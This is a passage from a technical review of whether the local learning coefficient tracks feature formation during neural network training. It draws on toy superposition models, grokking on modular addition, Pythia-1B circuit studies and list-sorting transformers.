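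A toy version shows how this works. Suppose three numbers affect the output only through their product, and the loss is

½(1 − *abc*)².

If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1 and gradient descent takes very small steps, each follows d*a*/d*t* = *a*²(1 − *a*³). The loss takes 7.4 units of time to fall 10% below its starting value, and another 2.1 to fall 90% below it. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1, then d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*, and the loss falls fastest at the start.

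The same reasoning applies to the induction circuit in language models, whose two heads depend on each other. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) points out that a previous-token head reduces the loss only if something like an induction head uses its output. Neither head receives much gradient signal until the other has partly formed.

The parts are learned smoothly only when each is learned alone, though. In the joint toy run, each number goes from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first 5 units of time and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the next 4.5. With an emergence threshold of 0.3, each would count as formed at *t* ≈ 6.7, when the loss had fallen by only 5%. Features can therefore be dated before the visible drop in loss even when they cause it.

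### What would count as agreement

Because some features form gradually, a fair test should measure how much they grow instead of only when they cross a threshold. With ρ_i(*t*) as the decoder norm of feature *i* divided by its maximum, total growth per doubling between two checkpoints is

G_k = Σ_i max(0, ρ_i(t_k) − ρ_i(t_(k−1))) / log₂(t_k/t_(k−1)).

The test would divide the average of G near LLC boundaries by its average elsewhere. Both records would come from the same run and checkpoints, and the tolerance for "near" would be chosen in advance. If features form between plateaus, the ratio should be below 1 and lower than in at least 95% of circular shifts. A ratio well above 1 would support the looser idea that bursts fall on boundaries. A ratio in the middle of the shifted values would mean the checkpoints show no connection. The result should also hold across several training seeds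 and at least two warm-up lengths.

Deliberately changing when one event happens would be stronger evidence. Changing the overall learning rate is not enough, since it could shift both records for unrelated reasons. Adding more possible labels is more selective. Singh and colleagues found that this made copying slower to learn and delayed the whole circuit, but matching was learned about as fast as before. If the same change delayed an LLC boundary and the growth of the copying features by a similar factor, but did not delay features unrelated to the circuit, a shared trend would be an unlikely explanation.

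## Evidence from small models whose features are known

Finding out when features form in a language model requires a dictionary, which introduces artefacts. The toy model of superposition, a tiny autoencoder, avoids this problem because its features are visible in its weights.

The usual version has six inputs and only two hidden dimensions. It tries to reproduce its input *x* as

ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*),

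where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W has six columns, one per input. Each column is an arrow in a plane and gives the direction of one feature. An arrow of zero length means that the model doesn't represent that input. With six arrows in a plane, some features must overlap. The overlap costs little when the inputs are sparse (mostly zero at any one time), because the biases can cancel small amounts of interference.

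### Polygons and their LLCs

The claim that the LLC follows feature formation goes back to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues. They used the sparsest possible data, in which exactly one input is non-zero and takes a random value between 0 and 1. They showed that the loss has zero gradient when the arrows form various regular polygons. In a pentagon, for example, five arrows of equal length point to the corners and the sixth has zero length.

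| Solution | Features represented | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one positive bias | 4 | 0.104 | Unknown | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The exact values come from counting parameters. The model has 12 weights and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions affect it at the hexagon, and the LLC is 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two weights and bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 14/2.

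In the pentagon with a positive bias, the sixth arrow still has zero length, but its bias is exactly 1/12, the average value of that input, so the model outputs the average for the one input it can't represent. The LLC is 1.5 higher than in the plain pentagon, the same increase as going from the plain pentagon to the hexagon, even though no feature has formed. Going from the pentagon with a positive bias to the hexagon would add a feature without changing the LLC.

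To observe transitions during training, Chen and colleagues started from a slightly perturbed square. They trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data) and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known solutions. It dropped when the arrows or biases changed, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Their appendix shows seven runs, which they describe as all the runs with a transition among 30 seeds. In three, the square became a pentagon, and in the other four, the model moved between variants of the square in which large negative biases had switched off some of the corners.

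This is good evidence that the LLC jumps when a network moves between two solutions, at least if training starts near one of them. The timing is approximate because the plotted LLC is smoothed over six measurements, or about 180 epochs. The free-energy formula also predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples. Bayesian sampling confirmed this switch between 600 and 700 samples, but it never occurred during training with gradient descent. Chen and colleagues note that this can happen when two solutions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

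In *Toy Models of Superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis reproduced these results and extended them to ten levels of sparsity, with about 4,000 runs in total. Solutions with lower loss generally had higher LLC estimates. Randomly initialised networks rarely reached the hexagon and often had "dead" neurons, which stayed inactive throughout training. A network's final features therefore depend a lot on its initial weights.

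### Predicting how long a transition takes

If free energy governs these transitions, it might also predict how long they take. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a rule based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the logarithm of the transition time depends linearly on the change in free energy.

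For 60 toy models, the fitted line sloped upwards when Lakkapragada detected the transitions with a smoothed loss curve, and downwards with a simpler method without smoothing. Lakkapragada calls this experiment inconclusive. In a second experiment, 168 of 500 networks trained on modular addition eventually generalised. The line for these 168 sloped downwards but fitted poorly. Lakkapragada counts this as support, although the paper's formula as written implies an upward slope. The Arrhenius law also concerns the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada leaves to future work.

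Lakkapragada also measured how the LLC grows with the difficulty of a task, but in other kinds of network. In larger autoencoders, it rose almost linearly with the number of independent directions in the data (*R*² = 0.998). The hidden layer was also made wider as the data became more complex, so the number of parameters rose linearly too, and the increase in the LLC may reflect that rather than the number of features.

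### Twenty seeds and a change of sparsity

An informal study posted on an online forum in May 2026 tested more directly whether the LLC tracks how structure forms in the toy model. The study used 20 networks trained with the same settings but different seeds, and looked for a sudden rise in the effective rank of W from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix uses its dimensions. Under the usual entropy-based definition, 1.81 means a split of about 72% to 28% between the two dimensions, and 2.00 means an even split.

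Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, and the measurable LLC effect coincided with the later jump in rank.

Clean jumps occurred in only five of the 20 runs, which is unsurprising because Chen and colleagues saw transitions in a similar share of theirs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

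The rise in effective rank from 1.81 to 2.00 means that an uneven arrangement of feature vectors became even, which doesn't require a new vector. This is a different event from the change of a square into a pentagon, because every regular polygon uses both dimensions equally and so has an effective rank of 2.00. Plausibly, the vectors grew first and settled into a balanced arrangement later. A crosscoder would probably record the later event as changes in the direction or norm of existing features, and a list of the steps at which features emerge would miss it.

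The evidence on timing is fairly weak. If the LLC rises over training, it will be higher at a late jump than at most earlier points, whether or not the two are connected. The estimator is also less reliable when the loss is still falling steeply, as it may have been around step 700, so it could have missed an early response. A useful control would be to compare the change in the LLC around each jump with the change over the same steps in runs without a jump.

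The author also compared a sparsity of 0.7, the experiment's standard setting, with 0.3. At 0.3, the network represented only two features and had no superposition, so the rank jump didn't occur. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much during training as at 0.7. The author concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general changes during training and is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

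This is a good reason not to treat every change in the LLC as a new feature, but the factor of three is hard to interpret. If sparsity is the probability that an input is zero, as in the standard toy model, inputs are non-zero 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. More frequent inputs make the loss more steeply curved, which can raise LLC estimates by itself. Neubauer and Assis warn against comparing their LLC estimates across sparsities because the absolute values depend heavily on the sampler settings.

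A network without superposition still has to find its two features and adjust its biases, and both can change the LLC. At a sparsity of 0.426, one network that Neubauer and Assis started as a hexagon took a long time to turn all its biases positive and reach a new loss level. The forum study therefore shows that the LLC can change a lot without a rank jump, but it does not show that the change was unrelated to structure. The study is also one author's work on one kind of network, and the write-up, which mentions a manuscript in preparation, gives neither a formula for drift nor an error range for the ratio.

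### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is another task with a well-understood solution. The network receives two numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by *p*. Networks often memorise the training examples quickly but become accurate on unseen examples only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact LLC formulas for two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their input. Each hidden neuron has 2*p* incoming and *p* outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one of the 3*p* directions doesn't matter. For *K* neurons, this gives

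λ = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2,

provided that the neurons are sufficiently distinct and the network isn't too wide. With *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the LLC is 80,896. If the solution effectively uses fewer neurons, the same formula applies with a smaller *K*.

For a memorising network, they treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values. The LLC then lies between *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 and *pK*/2, or between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the same network. This formula isn't directly comparable with the one for the generalising network, because it counts only the output weights. Taken at face value, the two formulas give memorisation the lower LLC, whereas Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one. The generalising solution would have to use fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 neurons to fall below even the top of the memorising range. The evidence that the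 LLC falls during grokking must therefore come from measurements.

Cullen and colleagues trained this network with 100 seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples increased sharply. The same pattern appeared with other values of *p*, widths and training settings. Higher learning rates were associated with lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking, but the learning rate could affect each independently.

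Until the end of grokking, the LLC added little to a simpler measure, the trace of the Hessian, which followed almost the same path. Afterwards the LLC kept falling towards a plateau while the trace rose. The two may have agreed earlier partly because the LLC estimator is sensitive to curvature. With Cullen and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30, γ = 5), the estimator gives 0.46 for a loss of *u*² but only 0.05 for 0.01*u*².

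Both measures peaked before the network generalised, so grokking would be a natural test of whether the LLC can predict generalisation. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have so far matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition. Researchers also can't identify a peak until the curve has started to fall.

Comparing final LLC values between networks is less informative, because a higher LLC need not mean that a network has learned to do more. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found that the estimated LLC of generalising networks grows linearly with the modulus *p*. Cullen and colleagues found the same, and also found that the LLC grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width generalised.

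Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied grokking from the feature side. They fitted sparse autoencoders and calculated each feature's share *p_i* of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ_i *p_i* log *p_i*).

Three equally active features give F = 3, while three features with 80%, 10% and 10% of the activity give about 1.9. In the experiment, F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, possibly because a few general features replaced many that only served to memorise examples. If so, features were forming while F fell. The growth measure *G* defined earlier counts only increases in decoder norms, so a study of grokking should also add up the decreases.

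The LLC rises when the toy model gains a corner and falls when a modular-addition network generalises, so one can't tell from the direction of an LLC change whether features formed. In both cases the change seems to reflect a move between solutions that leave different numbers of parameters free. The toy model shows this most clearly, because its runs pause near each solution and the exact LLCs of several solutions are known. There is much less reason to link an LLC change to a particular structural event in networks that never pause in this way, or in comparisons across datasets or sampler settings.

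## Evidence from pretrained language models

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a pretrained language model or has a complete list of its features. To work around this, Ji and colleagues chose a skill with a known algorithm, found the components of Pythia-1B that carry it out, and measured the loss landscape around each one. They studied the mechanism through ablation instead of fitting a dictionary of features, so their results don't directly show whether features form when the landscape changes.

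### A bracket-matching circuit

The task is to close nested brackets. After ( [ { } the next closing bracket has to be ]. A program can solve this with a stack, which here is a list of the brackets still open. Ji and colleagues used four types of bracket nested up to 16 deep, and scored the model only where the next token was a closing bracket. The fully trained Pythia-1B predicted the right token at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors (77%) were opening brackets, which are usually allowed there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

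They identified the circuit without using landscape measurements. They set the output of each of the 144 components to zero in turn, and also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it regained 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. Attention patterns, linear probes and narrower interventions then suggested roles for 26 components. The early ones encode the brackets and update the stack, several later heads read off which bracket type is needed, and late MLPs shape the final prediction. Removing the directions that encode the stack from the components that write to it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

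### Curvature, constrained directions and the quartic term

To study the loss landscape, they perturbed one component's parameters at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after as the loss. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. This isn't guaranteed for the training loss used in ordinary local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates.

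For random perturbations of size *r*, in units of a weight's typical magnitude, the average loss is

K(r) = r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms.

The coefficient A is the Fisher trace:

A = ½ Σ_i μ_i,

where μ_i is the curvature in direction *i*. (Strictly, A is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian of this loss.) Because A adds up curvature, a single steep direction can dominate it. B is the quartic coefficient. It is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola as the perturbation grows, and negative if the loss starts to level off. Comparing perturbations of size *r* and *r*/2 cancels the quadratic part:

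B ≈ [K(r) − 4K(r/2)] / (¾r⁴).

The third measure is a count of constrained directions, those in which a small move noticeably changes the predictions:

q = ½ Σ_i τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i).

Here τ is the inverse temperature, which earlier formulas wrote as nβ. A direction adds almost ½ if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below. For a purely quadratic loss, *q* is exactly what the LLC estimator should return. An invented component shows how the count differs from the trace when τr² is one million:

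| Curvatures | Fisher trace, A | Count, q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.505 | 1.0 |

Making an existing constraint four times steeper quadruples the trace but doesn't change the count. Adding a weak new constraint doubles the count but barely changes the trace.

In Pythia-1B, the number of constrained directions depended on the threshold. Raising τr² brought in ever flatter directions, and *q* was still growing at τr² = 10⁸, whereas a well-defined LLC would produce a plateau. The quartic term was tiny as long as the perturbations left the predictions nearly unchanged, typically about 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10⁴. The LLC can distinguish a quartic direction from an unused one, which is a main reason to prefer it to the Hessian, but this made almost no difference here.

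### How closely the two records move together

For each component, Ji and colleagues took the change in a landscape measure from one checkpoint to the next and correlated it with the change in the component's ablation effect. They used rank correlations and removed whatever the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. They then repeated the calculation with the wrong ablation record, using either the median over all components or the record of another component chosen at random. These are the median correlations:

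| Landscape measure | Own ablation record | Median record | Random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Curvature when scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect was 0.51. In a smaller set of 33 components, it was 0.55 on both the original strings and a fresh batch. However, the trace follows the trend of the whole model equally well, so most of the agreement comes from changes that the components share. Some of it is specific to individual components, because for 82% of them the trace matched the component's own ablation record better than it typically matched those of other components.

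The last row of the table measures how sharply the predictions change when one scales a component's output slightly up or down. Ablation scales the same output to zero, so the 0.97 mostly shows that slightly weakening a component and removing it have related effects. It is weak evidence that parameter geometry in general follows mechanism.

The count is the measure closest to an LLC, and it is much more specific to its component than the trace is. But its correlation with ablation changes was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where it mattered most, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by growing stronger along directions that are already constrained, as in the second row of the invented example. If features grow in the same way, an LLC might rise when a feature first appears and then fail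 to reflect most of its later growth. The growth measure G proposed earlier would then be a poor match for the LLC, and emergence steps would be a better one.

These correlations also provide little information about the burst of feature formation near step 1,000. The researchers used six checkpoints, including steps 512 and 2,000, to choose the settings and excluded them from the statistics. Of the remaining 148, 138 come after step 2,000. In a related analysis of pairs of components, the researchers kept a change only if both of its checkpoints were among the 148. If they applied the same rule to single components, they excluded every change between steps 256 and 3,000. The 0.51 therefore mainly describes the long, slow part of training.

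Two further results complicate any comparison made one component at a time. The eight attention heads in the first layer compensate for one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the score of the right bracket relative to a wrong one by 2.80, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the summed effects of removing each head alone (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

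Ji and colleagues also built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They found that the late rise in the Fisher trace came mostly from earlier parts of the network, which had changed the component's inputs. Changes to the component's own weights alone would have lowered its trace. A refined LLC restricted to one component could likewise change because of something that formed elsewhere in the network.

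They also ranked the components at the end of training. On the synthetic brackets, the LLC estimate and the ablation effect ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. This comparison uses a single checkpoint, so it does not test timing, but it does limit how far the agreement generalises. The natural text had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and nobody had checked that the same circuit handles both. The correlations also depended on the units of perturbation, rising to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text when they perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their typical size.

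### Samplers that leave the neighbourhood

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the landscape close to a checkpoint, so the sampler has to stay where the model still makes nearly the same predictions. To define this region, Ji and colleagues limited the KL divergence to 0.02 nats, the change in loss to 0.1 nats, the change in accuracy to 2 percentage points, and the movement of each weight matrix to half its typical weight size.

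They then ran the usual sampler, SGLD, on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. With the localisation strength of its reference implementation (γ = 100), none of the 48 chains ended inside the region, at either of two step sizes, because each update adds noise of variance η to every parameter. After 160 updates with η = 0.00001, a parameter has drifted by about √0.0016 = 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight in this model. The localisation term undoes only about 8% of a displacement over the whole chain. The gradient term also fine-tunes the model on the sampling data, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

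Increasing the spring strength γ doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the chains inside the region took a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss no longer influenced where they went. Ji and colleagues therefore discarded any draw that broke the limits.

They had also run a large SGLD sweep with much weaker settings, which shows what can happen to an LLC curve when the sampler wanders. For the full model at the last checkpoint, the average loss of the sampled parameters was 10.6 nats, against 1.4 for the checkpoint itself. Without the gradient term it was 11.6, so the sampler was damaging the model almost blindly. If the damaged models are about equally bad at every checkpoint, the estimate reduces to

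nβ × (a constant − the checkpoint's loss),

which is just the loss curve turned upside down. Across all 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. From step 2,000 onwards, a constant damaged loss explained only 18% to 49% of the variation, so the estimate does contain something else. The early rise, however, could be almost entirely the falling loss.

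The nearest thing to a feature in this study is a linear probe that predicts the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket from the residual stream. The SGLD estimates followed the probe's accuracy fairly well in overall level (0.46), but changes between neighbouring checkpoints did not follow it for the SGLD estimates (0.02), the Fisher trace (0.01) or the count (−0.05). On the strings with four bracket types, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) rose from 0.23 before training to 0.64 at step 2,000 and ended at 0.59. The model had therefore learned the variable before nearly all the changes in the statistics, so those changes are mostly small fluctuations and couldn't show whether learning it affected the landscape.

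### Stages and feature dates side by side

Without an LLC record and a feature record from the same run, we can instead compare two separate studies. Hoogland and colleagues found a bigram stage followed by the induction circuit in their small language model, and Ge and colleagues recorded when features appeared in Pythia. The small model was trained on about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens per step. Each Pythia step used 2,097,152 tokens, about as many as 21 steps of the small model.

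| Event | Study | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram stage ends | Hoogland and colleagues | 900 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| Most features begin to form | Ge and colleagues | about 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.7% |
| Previous-token heads strengthen | Hoogland and colleagues | 6,500–17,000 | 0.65–1.7 | 13–34% |
| Previous-token features appear | Ge and colleagues | 1,000–5,000 | 2.1–10.5 | 0.7–3.5% |
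| Induction heads form | Hoogland and colleagues | 8,500–17,000 | 0.85–1.7 | 17–34% |
| Induction features appear | Ge and colleagues | 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 | 7–70% |

The first two rows are similar in steps but differ by a factor of 23 in tokens. They also date slightly different events. The small model's bigram score reaches a minimum, which can be dated, and then gets worse as the model uses more context. In the Pythia models, the gap from the token statistics of real text fell quickly and then stayed low, which doesn't mark the end of a stage. The figure of about 1,000 steps from Ge and colleagues is instead when features start to form.

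In the previous-token rows, the small model's heads strengthened later than Pythia's features when measured in steps, but earlier when measured in tokens. Induction heads and induction features overlap between steps 10,000 and 17,000, but they are more than a factor of ten apart in tokens.

Ratios of dates within one run don't depend on the unit, so they can be compared across studies. In both studies, induction began at about ten times the date of the first event (8,500 against 900 steps, and 10,000 against 1,000). This similarity doesn't establish a common timetable, because the ratio depends on the model and the dictionary. In Pythia-160M, features active on repeated text existed from about step 2,000, which would make the ratio two. The gap between the two halves of the circuit also differs. The small model's induction heads began to form at 1.3 times the date of its previous-token heads,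 whereas in Pythia-6.9B the corresponding features are a factor of ten apart.

These differences have many possible causes. Pythia-6.9B is more than 2,000 times larger than the small model and has MLPs, which the small model lacks. Its vocabulary is about ten times larger, so its tokens cover more text on average. This also makes the number of possible bigrams about 100 times greater (2.5 billion against 25 million), which alone could slow bigram learning. Both models trained on text from the Pile, but the small one saw only a subset, and Ge and colleagues fitted their crosscoders on a different collection, SlimPajama. The learning rates and batch sizes also differ.

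Because of these differences, one study's dates can't be used to predict the other's. The table supports only a common order of events, which one would expect even if the loss landscape had nothing to do with feature formation. It can't show that Pythia has an LLC boundary near step 1,000, or that such a boundary would coincide with the start of feature formation.

### LLC curves for the Pythia models

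LLC estimates for the Pythia models themselves would remove most of these differences. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, provide them for sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including both sizes that Ge and colleagues studied. Their aim was to test whether the LLC predicts how far one can compress a model. Quantization, the main method they used, rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. A degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding, because more of its parameters can move without harm. For a model with *d* parameters and an allowed loss increase of ε, they argue that the number of bits needed per parameter is roughly

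b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The experiments measured the smallest number of rounding values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (*R*² of at least 0.98).

Urdshals and colleagues treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates for models of this size. The check is useful for the direction of change but weak for anything finer, because the LLC and the number of rounding values both rise during training, and each checkpoint's position along the line is close to its position in time. The straight-line fits also leave out some checkpoints. The formula fails badly on absolute values. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so for the largest model it gives about a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, while rounding to just four values already takes two bits. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that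 estimates in the hundreds are unrealistic for networks with millions or billions of parameters.

Their LLC curves run from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable there. The curve rises smoothly for every model with at least 160 million parameters. Only the three smallest models have irregular curves, and Ge and colleagues did not fit crosscoders to those.

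The curves can therefore be compared with the feature dates, but the comparison shows little. The turning point near step 1,000 comes before the curves begin. The curves cover the later part of the previous-token period and almost all of the induction period (steps 10,000 to 100,000), and they rise steadily throughout. Features do form while the LLC increases, but anything else that accumulates over training would also coincide with that increase. Smooth curves have no plateaus and so no stage boundaries, so they can't be used to test whether feature formation slows down at those boundaries.

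Large models could still develop in stages despite the lack of plateaus. The brief pauses that Hoogland and colleagues expected in larger models could fall between two measured checkpoints, and many structures forming at overlapping times could add up to a smooth curve.

There is a more basic doubt about what the Pythia curves measure, because the samples behind them almost certainly came from models that no longer made the same predictions as the checkpoints. Ji and colleagues did not test the settings used for these curves, which include a version of SGLD that gives each parameter its own step size, but the size of the estimates indicates how much the loss rose during sampling. An estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, and Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the sampled models' loss was on average 3.3 nats higher than the checkpoint's, and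 an estimate of 300 means it was 10 nats higher, which is about as bad as guessing at random. The limit of 0.1 nats that Ji and colleagues set would correspond to an estimate of 3.

By the same arithmetic, the small language model's LLC rise of 58 over training, with nβ = 21.7, means that the gap between sampled loss and checkpoint loss widened by 2.7 nats. The LLC curve can't simply be the loss curve inverted, because both fell in stage LM3. The smooth Pythia curves don't rule this out, since they would show a rising LLC and a falling loss whether or not the LLC simply mirrored the loss.

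One can check this without new sampling, because dividing each LLC estimate by 30 and adding the checkpoint's own loss gives the average loss of the sampled models. If that average stays about the same from step 2,000 to step 90,000, the LLC curve contains little information beyond the loss curve. If it changes, those changes are the part worth comparing with feature dates.

Extending the curves back over the turning point would also take little compute. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU for a single estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the 12 public checkpoints before step 2,000 would take about 42 GPU-hours. The LLC would be hardest to distinguish from the loss in that period, because the loss falls fastest then. A plateau near step 1,000 could count as a stage boundary only if the sampler had limits like those of Ji and colleagues.

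## Why a landscape measure cannot name what formed

Suppose a careful sampler did find a plateau in the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a Pythia model near step 1,000. That would date the end of a stage, but it wouldn't reveal what the model had learned during it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The LLC gives one number per checkpoint.
2. Networks with different structures can have the same LLC.
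3. One part of a network can become more complex while another becomes simpler, and the two changes can cancel.
4. The number makes no reference to the network's inputs or to what they mean.

If all four premises are true, a change in the LLC can't identify a structure without another measurement. The LLC is a single number by definition, but the other three premises need support.

### Four losses with the same LLC

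Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss has a minimum where both are zero. The LLC is the exponent in the volume law, so one can find it from the area where the loss is below a small tolerance ε. The areas below are calculated within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Area with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | The line *u* = 0 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
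| (*u* + *v*)² | The line *u* = −*v* | 4ε^(1/2) − ε | 1/2 |
| *u*²*v*² | The lines *u* = 0 and *v* = 0 | 4ε^(1/2) × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 |
| *u*⁴ + *v*⁴ | The single point *u* = *v* = 0 | about 3.7ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

These four losses describe different arrangements of the weights. With a loss of *u*², the network doesn't use *v*. With (*u* + *v*)², the two weights have the same effect and only their sum matters. A loss of *u*²*v*² is the earlier case of two weights that matter only through their product. With *u*⁴ + *v*⁴, each weight has its own effect, but small errors in either raise the loss very little.

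Other measurements can separate some of these cases. The Hessian rank is 1 for *u*² and (*u* + *v*)² and 0 for the other two. The logarithm in the area for *u*²*v*² also changes the apparent exponent at any finite tolerance, so halving ε from 10⁻⁴ gives about 0.41 instead of 0.5. But someone who measured 0.41 in an unknown network could not infer a product of two weights from it.

A list of possible solutions would make identification easier, but no such list exists for a language model. Even in the toy model of superposition, where one does exist, the hexagon and one of the pentagons both have an LLC of 8.5, so the LLC alone cannot distinguish them.

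### Changes that cancel

If one attention head comes to depend on six more quadratic weights while another comes to depend on six fewer, the LLC gains 3 and loses 3. The total stays the same, provided the two heads affect the loss separately.

Something like this may happen in real training runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimates LLCs for individual heads in the same two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages LM1 to LM5. Most of the model's heads are multigram heads, which predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps such as "prevent … from". In some of the additional training runs, the LLC of the whole model never fell, so LM3 was missing. The LLCs of the multigram heads still began to fall after LM2, and presumably something else in the model offset this. Hoogland and colleagues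 did find LM3 in all five of their own runs, so the sampler settings may also help explain why it was missing here.

A task can also move from one head to another. At step 8,500, a first-layer head seemed to be responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head was predicting it instead. The model could complete the phrase before and after the move, so a measure of the whole model need not change.

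### Swapping the vocabulary

The loss landscape does not depend on what the tokens mean, and we can show this exactly by relabeling them. We can replace every token in a trained language model's data according to a fixed scheme, so that "(" becomes "cat" and ")" becomes "dog", and rearrange the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices to match. The new model gives each translated text the same probability that the old model gave the original. Its loss landscape is therefore the same apart from the order of the coordinates, and so is its LLC at every checkpoint.

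However, the structures now have different names. For example, a circuit that closed brackets now predicts "dog" when an earlier "cat" is unmatched. No calculation on the loss landscape alone can tell the two models apart, so naming a structure requires looking at the text.

Ji and colleagues compare the LLC to a measurement of how far a machine's parts can move, and they compare intervention results to the machine's wiring diagram.

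### When the LLC falls as heads specialise

Whether the LLC rises or falls does not always show whether a structure has formed or disappeared. Grokking is one counterexample, and small transformers that sort lists provide another in which the change is easy to see.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. With two heads, the network quickly learned to sort. At first, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The heads then divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this as a move to a simpler solution.

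Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a two-head network on lists whose neighbouring numbers were about 2.2 apart on average, instead of 4.7. The heads again divided the numbers, but one head's share kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. Eventually the other head copied the whole range, while the first slightly lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to. They call this copy-suppression. Removing the suppressing head raised the loss slightly but didn't affect accuracy.

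An earlier post on the same kind of network, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, describes several more cases:

| Network | Change in the heads | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | They divide the numbers between them | Falls |
| Two heads, closer numbers | They divide the numbers, then one copies and the other suppresses | Falls further |
| One head | Its copying pattern becomes more regular | Falls slightly |
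| Two heads, noisy training lists | One becomes roughly the negative of the other | No matching change |
| Two heads, late in training | Their attention patterns settle into clear regions | No matching change |

The fall in LLC is hardest to explain by specialisation in the one-head network, because there are no other heads to share the work. Its LLC fell less than that of the other networks, so specialisation could still account for part of the fall in those networks. The post describes this explanation as intuitive but acknowledges that the evidence for it is not conclusive. The size of the fall was also not proportional to how far the heads had specialised.

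In the small language model, by contrast, the LLCs of individual heads rose while the heads were specialising rapidly and fell during a later period of refinement. The sign of the change alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of specialisation took place, or whether any did.

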